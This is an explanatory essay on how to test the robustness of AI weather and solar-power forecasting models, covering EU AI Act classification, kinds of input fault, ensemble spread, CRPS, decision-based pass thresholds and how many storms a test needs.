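It is unclear whether imbalance forecasts are high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the Commission places them outside the high-risk class, though it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. The Omnibus, adopted seven weeks later, classifies AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" as safety components. A long power cut can endanger health, so the two texts may conflict. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

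Weather forecasting is not in the infrastructure category or among the Commission's examples for it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas of Annex III, including recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and weather forecasting is not among them either. An AI model that only produces public hurricane forecasts is therefore probably outside Article 15, even if thousands of people use it to decide whether to evacuate. A weather model could still come under similar rules as part of another system. For example, the Omnibus requires new aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

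Whether the council's system counted as high-risk would depend on how it used the forecast. The Commission counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only provides traffic analysis. Software that sent out salting lorries automatically would probably be closer to the first, and software that showed the forecast to an official closer to the second, even though the same error could leave the same road icy in both cases.

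### The standards are late

If a provider follows harmonised standards, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues reported that by late 2025 the two bodies expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026 the Omnibus still cited delayed standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. But the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500 emphasizes, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

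When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, TR 24029-1 was the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. Part 2 of the series, on formal methods of proof, did not yet have European status. A planned Part 3 is expected to cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift, but again only for neural networks. The more specialized documents in the work programme concern computer vision and language, so they don't cover forecasts from weather data or hospital measurements.

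## Which imperfect inputs should a test use?

The AI Act requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" but doesn't list any, so a tester has to choose them. A sensible choice depends on how data reach the model, because a fault can enter at any stage. In weather forecasting, readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations first go through quality control. Data assimilation then produces the initial condition by merging the readings with a short forecast from an earlier time, which fills the gaps between instruments.

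Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026) follow the data along this path in *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, a white paper that the technology company Eviden produced for ECMWF. The paper is a review and contains no robustness tests of its own. It explains that such tests are difficult because a robust model must still be able to capture unstable weather, and because perturbations that resemble natural ones are "quite challenging" to find.

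A working forecaster meets at least seven kinds of fault.

| Fault | How to simulate it | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Draw a separate random error for every value | Average-case stability, or accuracy under noise |
| Errors correlated in space or time | Add a smooth random field, or an error that persists from hour to hour | The same, under more realistic conditions |
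| Constant bias | Add one offset to all readings from an instrument | Unchanged accuracy |
| Missing or stale values | Delete readings, or repeat old ones | Graceful degradation |
| Impossible values | Insert, say, a humidity of −20% | Repair or refusal |
| Change of data source | Start from a different estimate of the same atmosphere | Accuracy under shift |
| Deliberate tampering | Search for the most harmful small change | Worst-case robustness |

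### Why a model can filter out independent noise

Apart from cancelling out over neighbouring points, independent noise breaks the physical relations between variables, which makes it easier to tell apart from weather. Away from the equator, the large-scale wind speed is roughly

v = Δp / (cD),

where Δp is the pressure difference between two points, D is the distance between them, and c combines the density of air with the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Florence's latitude, c is about 0.0001 in standard units.

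In the Florence test, 10% noise changed the sea-level pressure at each point by about 1.4 hPa, so neighbouring points, 28 km apart, would typically differ by an extra 2 hPa. Under the formula relating pressure differences to wind, that corresponds to a wind of about 70 metres per second, as strong as in a Category 5 hurricane, in a direction that varies from one grid cell to the next. The noise added to the wind values themselves was much smaller and unrelated to the pressure noise. No real atmosphere looks like this, so a model trained on ERA5 can remove much of the noise without any information about that day's weather.

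If an error of 1.4 hPa instead builds up smoothly over 500 km, the formula gives a wind of only about 3 metres per second. The resulting atmosphere is wrong but plausible. As with a false reading of 7 °C on a winter evening, nothing in it would reveal the error.

Realistic bias is also narrower than the bias in the Florence test, which shifted all the variables at once. It usually comes from one instrument or one type of instrument, and it may drift. According to Schmidt and colleagues, weather centres estimate such a bias by comparing the instrument with others that don't share its fault, and then subtract the bias from its readings. A tester who perturbs the finished initial condition should therefore use the bias that remains after this correction. To test the correction as well, the tester has to add the bias to the raw readings.

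### How weather centres perturb their ensembles

Weather centres have long needed realistic errors for their ensembles, and since the 1990s some have used singular vectors. Winkler and Denhard describe these as patterns that point in the directions of fastest error growth, and cite an earlier finding that adding them to the initial uncertainty shortened the predictable period by about a day.

Bred vectors are simpler to compute. The forecaster makes a small change to the initial condition, runs the model with and without it, and subtracts one forecast from the other. The difference contains whatever has grown. The forecaster then scales it back down:

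new perturbation = sσ(f₁ − f₀) / h(f₁ − f₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the two forecasts, h measures the size of their difference, σ is the variable's usual standard deviation, and s sets the overall strength. The result becomes the starting change for the next cycle. Almeida and colleagues ran three cycles, beginning with smooth noise in the height of a mid-level pressure surface.

In ensembles of 50 forecasts, smooth noise that ignored the day's weather produced about as realistic a spread, and about as skilful probabilities, as perturbations that followed it. This held for the Pakistan floods and the Chinese heatwave of August 2022, and for the whole globe. It is some evidence that a test error needs to extend over a region but doesn't need to follow the day's weather closely. The evidence is indirect, because a perturbation that makes a useful ensemble may still imitate a fault poorly.

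A centre that runs an ensemble of only 50 forecasts can't sample every possible error, so it favours perturbations that will grow. A tester who uses the same perturbations to measure robustness will probably overestimate the damage from a typical error.

The size of an ensemble's perturbations can also misrepresent real input errors. An ensemble's spread should roughly equal the average error of its forecasts, so a model that damps small differences needs larger perturbations to reach the right spread. In Almeida and colleagues' tests, one kind of smooth noise worked best at a 35% scale. That is about 5 hPa for sea-level pressure, which is probably much more than the usual error in an initial condition.

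The alternative versions of ERA5 that Scher and Trügler used at Graz airport are a better starting point for an average-case test, because they preserve many of the links between variables.

The location of the error also matters. Pu and colleagues split their most harmful perturbations into a part near the cyclone and a part in its surroundings. The inner part moved the forecast track more for the cyclone Chanhom, while the outer part moved it more for Maysak and Chanthu. The complete perturbation moved the tracks much further than either part alone, so a test that always puts the fault near the storm would underestimate the risk. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) found that a slightly more southerly jet stream in the initial condition would have improved the forecast of Hurricane Ian.

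Perturbed inputs may also be more informative about a storm's track than about its strength. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) compared forecasts of 88 cyclones made by varying either the state of the atmosphere or the model's learned parameters. Varying the atmospheric state was more consistently associated with better track forecasts, while varying the parameters was more often associated with better intensity forecasts. Florence fits this pattern, since FourCastNetv2 made the storm too weak even with unperturbed inputs.

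### Moving a cyclone by 50 km

A misplaced cyclone is a good example of a plausible but wrong state. Zhu and An tested Pangu-Weather with cyclones in the tropical Atlantic and the north-western Pacific, set against a background of average conditions for the season. They made the storms 1 to 3 hPa stronger or weaker, or moved them 50 km.

The forecasts of track and intensity were highly sensitive to the initial state in both oceans, but in the Atlantic only larger changes had this effect. The changes of 1 to 3 hPa caused meaningful spread between forecasts in the Pacific but not in the Atlantic. Zhu and An think the Atlantic result differs from how numerical models typically behave. The responses to the 50 km shifts also differed from what they expected in both oceans, but their conference abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the difference.

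Pangu-Weather did well in the Atlantic if "stable" means an unchanged forecast, but badly if a good model should let such differences grow. The abstract reports no numerical model run that could settle this. As a rough guide for testers, a storm that starts 50 km too far west in a uniform surrounding wind should stay about 50 km too far west. If the gap closes, the model has probably smoothed the error away. This is easy to do on a quarter-degree grid, where 50 km is less than two cells.

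The average background makes the experiment easy to interpret, but it leaves out the situations where position matters most, such as a storm near a point where its possible paths diverge.

### Solar power from imperfect weather forecasts

Solar-power forecasters rely on weather forecasts, so errors in their inputs are unavoidable. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (Chen, Zhao and Chen, 2026) bases its test on the errors of HRRR, a high-resolution American weather model. The researchers compared HRRR's past forecasts with observations and found that its errors tended to persist from one hour to the next, with an average correlation of about 0.5. The errors were also larger under cloud than under clear skies.

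They reproduced both features with a short formula. Let C be the sunlight that would reach the ground under a clear sky, G the sunlight that really does, and K = G/C the clearness of the sky (capped at 1.2). The noisy forecast of sunlight at hour t is

max(0, G + bC + Cεₜσₜ),

with σₜ = s(1 + α(1 − K)) and εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + ηₜ.

Here b is a constant bias, s sets the strength of the noise, and α increases the noise under cloud. The persistence ρ is the share of one hour's error that carries over to the next, and η is a fresh random draw with variance 1 − ρ², so the typical size of the error doesn't depend on ρ. Chen and colleagues then recalculated direct and scattered sunlight from the noisy total, so that the three values remained consistent.

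The study covered 100 sites, 20 in each of five climate zones of the United States. Six models predicted the next 24 hours of solar power from the past 72 hours of data and a weather forecast. The models were trained on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested on data from 2024. The power data came from a simulated solar plant, because dirty panels, repairs and faults at a real plant would have made the effect of the weather errors harder to see.

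Which model performed best depended on the noise. The three that matter most here are LightGBM, GRU and PatchTST. LightGBM combines many decision trees, and Chen and colleagues trained a separate version of it for each hour being forecast, whereas GRU and PatchTST are neural networks that process the whole sequence of hours together.

| Weather forecast given to the models | Most accurate model |
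|---|---|
| Perfect | LightGBM in all five zones |
| Strong independent errors (s = 0.3, ρ = 0) | GRU in all five zones |
| Weaker, persistent errors (s = 0.1, ρ = 0.5) | PatchTST in three zones, LightGBM in two |

The last two rows differ in both strength and persistence, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Other results hold the strength at 0.5 and vary only the persistence. As it rose, LightGBM's average error hardly changed, going from 0.299 to 0.300 of the mean power. The errors of GRU and PatchTST grew, and the increase became significant as the persistence approached 0.9, which is well above the typical value.

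A simple average shows why. If a model averages the sunlight forecasts for three neighbouring hours, the error in the average has a standard deviation of

√(3 + 4ρ + 2ρ²) / 3

times that of a single hour. With independent errors this is 0.58, so averaging removes 42% of the error. At a persistence of 0.5 it removes 22%, and at 0.9 only 4%. A model that uses one hour at a time gains nothing from averaging and therefore loses nothing when the errors persist. A test with independent noise would flatter GRU and PatchTST by giving them errors that they can filter out.

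Part of LightGBM's weakness comes from its inputs. It received the weather forecast only for the hour it had to predict, so it could not have averaged the forecasts for neighbouring hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models received the same information in different forms, and that the comparison therefore reflects more than the models' design.

In 250 test cases with strong independent noise, the weather forecast's share of influence on LightGBM's predictions fell by a median of 39 percentage points, while past power output and other inputs gained influence. Training only on perfect weather forecasts would not teach a model to rely on them less, so the shift suggests that LightGBM trained on noisy forecasts too, although the paper doesn't make this clear. If LightGBM did, the experiment measures how well models learn to allow for a kind of error present in their training data,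 and is weaker evidence about how they handle other kinds.

The formula also adds some bias, because sunlight can't fall below zero and negative values have to be replaced with zero. Suppose the forecast for an overcast noon is 200 watts per square metre, a clear sky would give 800, and α is 1. At a strength of 0.3, the noise has a standard deviation of 420 watts, and replacing negative values with zero raises the average forecast from 200 to about 286 watts. On dark days, a test with heavy noise therefore partly measures how a model handles biased inputs.

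The models' errors also varied by climate. A day ahead, they reached 0.147 to 0.171 of clear-sky power in the arid zone and 0.255 to 0.305 in the humid continental zone, where clouds change in more complex ways. A robustness result from a desert site could therefore be far too optimistic for a cloudier one.

Chen and colleagues describe their artificial errors as an approximation. The temperature errors were independent from hour to hour and had no link to the errors in sunlight, and the formula does not reproduce how errors spread across a region. *Day ahead PV power prediction intervals* uses real ECMWF forecasts for Desert Rock, Nevada, to estimate how errors vary together and how this changes over time. A tester could draw artificial errors from such an estimate to include some of the missing links.

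### Missing readings and new data sources

Tests usually simulate missing data by deleting some at random. *OMG-HD* (2024) describes an AI model that forecasts directly from observations, including those from weather stations. Its developers removed 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the stations when making forecasts. The model was still more accurate than HRRR, except for temperature and wind speed at some hours.

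Random deletion is a mild test, for much the same reason that independent noise is. If half the stations vanish at random, the chance that a town loses all five of its nearest stations is about 3%. A regional power cut could remove all five at once, perhaps during a severe storm. A tester should also delete whole regions and whole types of instrument.

A test can use real gaps in the data. *HealDA* (2026) presents an AI system for data assimilation, which turns observations into an initial condition for a forecast. Its 2022 data lacked readings from some satellite instruments for up to a month, possibly because of mistakes in preparing the dataset. The error in the initial condition rose by about 5–10% for most variables, with larger swings for the height of a mid-level pressure surface. These figures don't measure the effect on the resulting forecasts.

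HealDA receives a zero for each missing reading, together with a separate map of which readings exist. The map is essential because it distinguishes missing readings from real zeros. If the council's computer stored a missing July temperature as 0 °C without marking it as missing, the rule x − 6 would forecast −6 °C and the lorries would go out. Conventional data assimilation has additional protection because it starts from a short forecast that still contains information from earlier readings.

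A stale value is harder to detect than a missing one. If the council's thermometer stuck at 2 p.m., it would keep reporting a real temperature from earlier that day, which would pass any range check. A tester can simulate this by repeating an old reading under a new time stamp. For a global weather model, the tester can replace the values for one region or one variable with those from six or twelve hours earlier.

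A change of data source can cause problems even when every value is reasonable. Researchers often start AI models from the ERA5 reanalysis, but a daily forecast has to start from an operational analysis, which a weather centre produces in time for that forecast. The two differ in small, systematic ways. Almeida and colleagues note that one version of GraphCast received extra training on ECMWF's operational data, but their study used a version without it and started all the AI models from ERA5. Their results therefore apply most directly to forecasts that start from reanalysis.

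To measure the effect, a tester can run the same model on the same dates, starting from each source in turn. Scoring the forecasts against ERA5 would favour the one that started from ERA5, so independent station readings would be fairer. The tester should repeat the comparison whenever the weather centre changes its assimilation method, which Schmidt and colleagues list as a possible cause of drift in a model's inputs.

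Fewer studies have tested models on inputs that combine several faults. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* uses complete fields and describes satellite observations with realistic coverage, uncertainty and gaps as a natural next step.

### When should a forecaster reject the input?

Rejecting an input makes sense when the forecaster has something better to use. Suppose the council's forecasts have a mean squared error of 1 with an accurate thermometer and 5 with one that reads two degrees too high. If the chance of such a fault is p, the expected error is 1 + 4p. If the next town's forecast has an error of 3, the council should use that instead of its own reading when p is above one half. Without that forecast, it might do better to use the doubtful reading and warn the driver.

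Weather centres make similar decisions about individual observations. Before assimilation, they compare a reading with the normal range for the place and season. During assimilation, they calculate the probability that the reading is wrong. They also keep blocklists of unreliable sources. Schmidt and colleagues warn that a single broken sensor could do more damage in an AI system than in a physical model, which has constraints such as the conservation of energy. They present no experiment comparing the two.

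*Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) recommends such checks to developers of weather models. Developers "must" test their data for missing values, duplicates and outliers. They "should" check that inputs are physically plausible, monitor their distribution, and have a procedure to keep producing forecasts when some input data are unavailable. The guidelines set no limits for any of these checks.

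To test a rejection rule, the tester mixes faulty inputs with sound ones and counts how many faulty inputs the rule accepts and how many sound ones it rejects. The sound inputs should include real readings from record-breaking weather. Otherwise, a rule that rejects values outside the normal range might score well in the test but discard the first accurate readings of an unprecedented heatwave.

False rejections can outnumber correct ones. Suppose one initial condition in 1,000 is faulty, and a check catches 99% of the faulty ones but also rejects 1% of the sound ones. About ten in eleven rejections would then be mistakes, and a centre that issues four forecasts a day would withhold about 15 good ones a year. The test should therefore continue past the rejection and measure whether the replacement forecast arrives on time and how accurate it is.

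The random starting states in the Florence study would make a good rejection test, in which the correct result is an alarm and no forecast. A simple check could compare the winds in the input with those the pressure map implies. The humidity limits that Lizerbram and colleagues propose could make such faults harder to find, because a program that corrects the values before anyone checks them removes the clearest sign that something is wrong.

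Deliberate tampering is the hardest fault to reject, because an attacker can choose changes that pass the checks. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) reports that nobody has observed such an attack on an operational system, and that one would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. It also identifies possible motives, since forecasts affect commodity prices and the energy trade. The paper recommends monitoring the inputs for anomalies, but even a very good statistical test would have missed most of the perturbations that Imgrund and colleagues designed for GenCast. A worst-case search should therefore target the whole system, with its quality control switched on, and count only the harmful changes that get through.

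## What should a test measure, and what should count as a pass?

Whether a change in a forecast is harmful depends on what people do with the forecast. If a hurricane's predicted landfall moves 30 km along an empty coast, nobody has to act differently. The same change near a town can determine whether its residents need to leave. A tester should therefore start with a decision that depends on the forecast, and write down five things before running any model. The table lists them for an imaginary coastal town.

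| What to write down | The town's entry |
|---|---|
| The decision | Whether to order an evacuation 48 hours before landfall |
| The quantity that drives it | The probability that the storm comes ashore within 60 km of the town |
| The faults | Missing aircraft readings, a regional error in pressure and wind, a storm centre misplaced by 50 km |
| The tolerance and its reason | How much a fault may add to the expected cost of wrong decisions |
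| The reference forecast | A physical ensemble started from the same sound and faulty data |

A test has to measure the quantity that matters to the decision. The average track error in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* would not suit the town, because it gives errors at landfall no more weight than errors elsewhere on the track.

The tester also has to decide which system to test. Japan is the World Meteorological Organization's lead centre for checking ensemble forecasts, and the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) tells weather centres to verify the complete system "as used operationally", but excludes statistically corrected output. That exclusion makes sense for comparing centres' raw ensembles, but a town that acts on corrected probabilities should test those.

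### Four measurements and a score

The change in the forecast is |f(x + δ) − f(x)|, and the change in its error is

L(f(x + δ), y) − L(f(x), y),

which is positive if the fault made the forecast worse. The tester should report both.

Physical validity is the share of forecasts that pass a set of checks, for instance that humidity stays between 0 and 100%, that winds fit the pressure map and that the total mass of air stays constant. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, explain why AI models need such checks more than numerical ones do. Developers build physical balances into a numerical model, so a violation is a sure sign of a mistake in its design or code. In an AI model, the balances are at best an "acquired trait", and satisfying them in the test cases doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy them in the next storm,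 so the checks should keep running after the test.

The fourth measurement is whether the stated uncertainty grows as the inputs get worse. For an ensemble of m forecasts F₁ to Fₘ with mean F̄, the spread is

s = √[(1/m) Σ (Fⱼ − F̄)²].

Over many cases, the typical spread should roughly equal the root mean square error of F̄. (For a perfectly reliable ensemble of m members, the mean squared error is (m + 1)/(m − 1) times the mean squared spread, so with 50 members the typical error should be about 2% larger than the spread.) A sample table in the Japanese guideline gives figures for sea-level pressure north of 20°N in October 2003. One day ahead, the spread was 2.1 hPa and the error 1.7 hPa, so the spread was too large. Nine days ahead, they were almost equal, at 7.3 and 7.4 hPa.

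A tester should repeat this comparison at each level of fault. If the error rises from 105 to 150 km when the aircraft readings are missing, but the spread stays at 105 km, the forecast has become overconfident just when the town needs to know that it is less accurate.

But an ensemble can widen only if something indicates that the data are worse. When readings are missing, the weather centre can detect the gap and start the ensemble from a wider range of states. A false reading that looks plausible gives no such sign. Testers can reasonably require a wider spread when readings are missing or flagged, but they can judge hidden faults only by the errors those faults cause.

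The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines accuracy and stated uncertainty in one number:

CRPS = ∫ (P(z) − O(z))² dz.

P(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and O(z) is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 above it. A lower CRPS is better. For a single forecast without probabilities, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to come ashore at the town or 100 km north of it. An ensemble with one member at each place scores 25 km whichever happens. A single forecast scores 50 km on average, whether it is for the town, the other place or the midpoint. The CRPS is a proper score, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

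Ensemble size affects the score. A reliable 50-member ensemble scores about 2% worse than an unlimited one from the same model, while a 1,000-member ensemble scores only 0.1% worse. Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Bröcker and colleagues recommend "fair" versions of scores, which correct for ensemble size.

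A good CRPS is also weaker evidence when developers have trained the model to minimize it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* lists three AI ensembles trained this way: AIFS-ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop of more than 200 experts, who noted that training on some scores leads to forecasts that are too smooth, and training on others to forecasts with too much rain. Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether testers should use different scores from those used in training. It seems safest to include at least one measure that the developers did not optimize, such as the cost of decisions based on the forecast. For rainfall forecasts, CAWCR, an Australian research centre, had earlier recommended using several measures rather than a single summary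 score.

### When too little movement is a failure

None of this yet determines how far a forecast ought to move. One way to find out is to give the same perturbations to a trusted physical model g and calculate

R = typical |f(x + δ) − f(x)| / typical |g(x + δ) − g(x)|.

A predictor that never changes its forecast has an R of 0. If the tester requires R to be between 0.5 and 2, this predictor fails, and so does a model that exaggerates every small difference. Without the physical model, the tester could not tell whether a movement of 100 km reflects a fault in the AI model or a real property of the storm.

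The tester should calculate R separately for large and small weather patterns. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble, all started on 26 June 2021. For wind patterns about 4,000 km across, all four soon had about the same spread as the physical ensemble. For patterns of about 400 km, the NeuralGCM ensemble started with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's difference kinetic energy and stayed below it throughout. A global average would probably have hidden this shortfall.

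The physical model can be wrong too. The comparison is most useful with errors of realistic size, since AI and physical models differ mainly in how they respond to tiny ones. A perfect match with the physical model may not be worth pursuing. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather, whose errors grow more like a physical model's, was skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the one-day version. A model whose R is outside the limits should not pass until results from many real storms justify the difference.

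Another check, which needs no physical model, is to compare successive forecasts of the same storm. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) relied heavily on DeepMind's model to forecast Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, NHC director Michael Brennan cited the model's past performance and said that AI models "have shown more consistency" from one run to the next. Conventional models had initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, but Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as DeepMind's model had predicted from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

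Consistency alone is weak evidence, because each run starts from newer observations and should change in response to them. Let f₁ be the forecast three days ahead and f₂ the forecast for the same moment two days ahead. If both make the best use of the data in the sense of least squared error, then

mean (f₁ − y)² − mean (f₂ − y)² = mean (f₂ − f₁)².

The fall in the squared error equals the squared revision. If the typical error falls from 150 km to 100 km over that day, the typical revision should be √(150² − 100²), or about 112 km. If it is only 60 km, the model reacts too little to new data, and forecasters could improve it by moving each forecast further in the direction of its latest revision. If it is 150 km, the model overreacts. Overreaction also happens in practice. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the NHC, told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" between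 runs.

### Two models for one town

Suppose a needless evacuation costs the imaginary town F, and a hit without an evacuation costs M more than a hit with one. If the probability of a hit is p, staying has an expected cost of pM and leaving has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The town should therefore evacuate when

p > F / (F + M).

With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 10%.

The town can choose between two AI models. Model A barely reacts to differences in its starting state, and model B reacts about as much as the physical model does. Both have a typical error of 105 km in the landfall position. Suppose both predict that a storm will come ashore 120 km up the coast from the town. Model A's ensemble has a spread of 40 km, which (assuming a bell curve) implies a 7% chance of landfall within 60 km of the town. Model B's ensemble has a spread of 100 km, which implies a 24% chance. Given the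 typical error of 105 km, 24% is about right. The town would leave if it used model B, but not if it used model A.

The next table extends the example to 200 storms, 40 of which hit. The ratios, scores and costs are calculated from the other figures, which are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical movement under realistic input errors (also the ensemble's spread) | 40 km | 100 km | 105 km |
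| Typical error in landfall position | 105 km | 105 km | 110 km |
| Spread divided by error | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CRPS | 67 km | 59 km | 62 km |
| Hits with a warning, out of 40 | 22 | 36 | 35 |
| Needless evacuations | 20 | 50 | 52 |
| Cost of wrong decisions | 182 | 86 | 97 |

Model A is the most stable, and only it would pass a rule that allowed no more than 50 km of movement. But it misses 18 storms that hit the town, and wrong decisions based on its forecasts cost the town more than evacuating for every storm, which would mean 160 needless evacuations at a total cost of 160. The average position error doesn't distinguish the two AI models.

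Any evacuation threshold implies a trade-off between lives and needless evacuations, though people may object to making one. A town that evacuates at a 10% chance of a hit treats a missed hit as nine times as bad as a needless evacuation. With the warnings in the table, model B is better as long as a missed hit is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a needless evacuation, so the exact ratio matters little here.

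### A tolerance from the same costs

The 100 km of movement in the table is the response to the ordinary uncertainty in the starting state, which the ensemble has already turned into a probability. The tolerance concerns an added fault, such as missing aircraft readings. Suppose the probability is p with sound data and q with the fault. If p and q are on the same side of the threshold, the town does the same thing and the fault costs nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the wrong decision adds an expected cost of

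(F + M) × |p − F/(F + M)|,

which is 10 × |p − 0.1| for this town. If the town accepts an added cost of up to 0.3, or about a third of a needless evacuation, then p may be at most 3 percentage points from the threshold. So a fault counts as a failure if it reverses the decision when the forecast from sound data was below 7% or above 13%.

The limit of 0.3 is still a choice, but the town can discuss it more easily than a limit in kilometres. No single distance would work, because the shift needed to change the decision depends on where the ensemble is centred. If an ensemble with a spread of 105 km centres on a landfall 170 km from the town, the probability is just over 13%, and a fault that moves the forecast landfall 20 km further away cancels the evacuation. When the same ensemble centres on the town, the probability is 43%, and a shift of 100 km only lowers it to 29%, so the evacuation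 still goes ahead.

This tolerance treats the probability from sound data as correct, and model A could easily meet it, because its forecasts hardly move. It therefore has to be one condition among several. The town might pass a model only if:

- its wrong decisions with sound data cost no more than the physical model's;
- added faults cause failures in fewer than 1% of storms;
- its spread is between 0.8 and 1.25 times its error, and R is between 0.5 and 2;
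- every forecast that breaks a physical limit raises an alarm.

Model A fails on cost, on spread and on R, which is 0.38. Model B meets the requirements that the table covers.

### How many storms does a test need?

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

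p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 30 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with one failure.

The trials have to be independent storms, but the 30 runs at each noise level in the Florence test all used the same storm. If none of those 30 had failed by some agreed standard, the 9.5% limit on the failure rate would apply only to new random noise added to that one starting state. For hurricanes in general, n is 1 and the limit is 95%.

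Several runs on each of several storms are somewhere in between. If k runs per storm have a correlation of ρ in their results, N runs in total are worth roughly

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten storms, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth about 12. For the same reason, a tester who estimates the uncertainty by resampling the results should resample whole storms, not single runs.

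Independent storms are scarce. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison over 13 named Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, the average position error was 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for GFS, the main American model. One season can reveal a difference in averages that large, but it has too few storms to rule out rare failures. Even if a model handled all 13 storms without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 storms without a failure, or 23 seasons at 13 storms a year.

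Testing on storms from every ocean helps by enlarging the sample. If a model had no failures on 178 cyclones, the number in the study by Chalumeau and colleagues, the limit would fall to 1.7%. Older storms help less because many are in the models' training data. The evaluation plan that followed the WMO workshop aims to avoid such overlap. Bröcker and colleagues warn that most evaluations of AI forecasts cover only one or a few years, and recommend statistical methods that show how much the results could vary over longer periods.

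The NHC is cautious for similar reasons. DeepMind's model gave forecasters early confidence that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it struck Jamaica in 2025. But Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that Wallace Hogsett, the NHC's science and operations officer, put more weight on results over a whole season.

### Averages, worst cases and thresholds

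Average cost is a suitable measure for a government that pays for many evacuations over many years, because its good and bad decisions add up. A single town may face only one major hurricane in a generation, so it has more reason to care about the worst results. A model can do well on average and still do less well on some storms. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, found that DeepMind's ensemble beat every other model in track and intensity over the 2025 season, but Freedman notes that it did not do equally well on every storm.

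The single worst result in a test is a poor measure because it tends to get worse as the test gets longer. A model tested on 300 storms would look more fragile than the same model tested on 30. The average of the worst tenth of results is fairer. The tester should also report results separately for dangerous types of storm, such as those that strengthen rapidly. If these make up a tenth of all storms, a model could fail on 9% of them and still have an overall failure rate below 1%. Showing a failure rate below 1% for that type alone would again take 299 storms of that type.

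Whoever runs the test should fix the thresholds, the storms and the measures in advance. If a tester compares two equally good models on 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. Bröcker and colleagues point out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to pick the variables, periods and scores that flatter them, and that objective scores don't fully prevent this. The town should therefore set the pass mark, since it bears the consequences of a wrong decision, and should publish every measure it planned to use.

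Forecasting bodies do not yet offer a pass mark for AI models. The Japanese guideline specifies formulas and file formats for exchanging results, but not how good the results must be. Schmidt and colleagues noted in February 2026 that WMO guidelines were lacking on most topics related to AI forecasting. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* describes work on a common framework through the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, which will compare AI, physical and hybrid models. The project's plan covers physical consistency, extreme events and tropical cyclones, with special attention to regions global studies often neglect, such as Africa and South Asia.

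### After the model passes

A pass applies to one version of a model with one set of data sources. The town, or the weather service that advises it, should keep a fixed set of test storms and rerun them whenever the model or its data sources change.

Between changes, monitoring the inputs gives the fastest warning. Schmidt and colleagues suggest tracking the inputs' means, variances and share of values within set limits. For large datasets, they recommend measuring the distance between the distributions of current inputs and a reference set. Monitoring inputs would not reveal a change in how the weather responds to them, so the service also has to monitor forecast accuracy.

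Accuracy takes longer to judge. In a season of 13 storms, a model that fails on 1% of storms has a 12% chance of at least one failure, and a model that fails on 10% has a 75% chance. One failure therefore justifies a review but doesn't show that the model has become unsafe. A season without failures is not much reassurance, since the worse model would get through about a quarter of seasons without one.

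The NHC introduced AI models in stages, which limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. According to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), the center first tested the tools with its partners, then let forecasters use them as guidance alongside other models during the 2025 season. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the consensus aids that combine several models into one forecast.

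Full testing may be impractical because, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, a thorough assessment can take a great deal of computing, time and infrastructure. Computing is less of an obstacle for AI weather models, which finish a forecast in minutes. Physical models take hours on a supercomputer, so the reference runs would probably need the most computing. Testers can reduce it by using archived physical ensembles for the comparisons with sound data, and doing new runs only for the most important faults.

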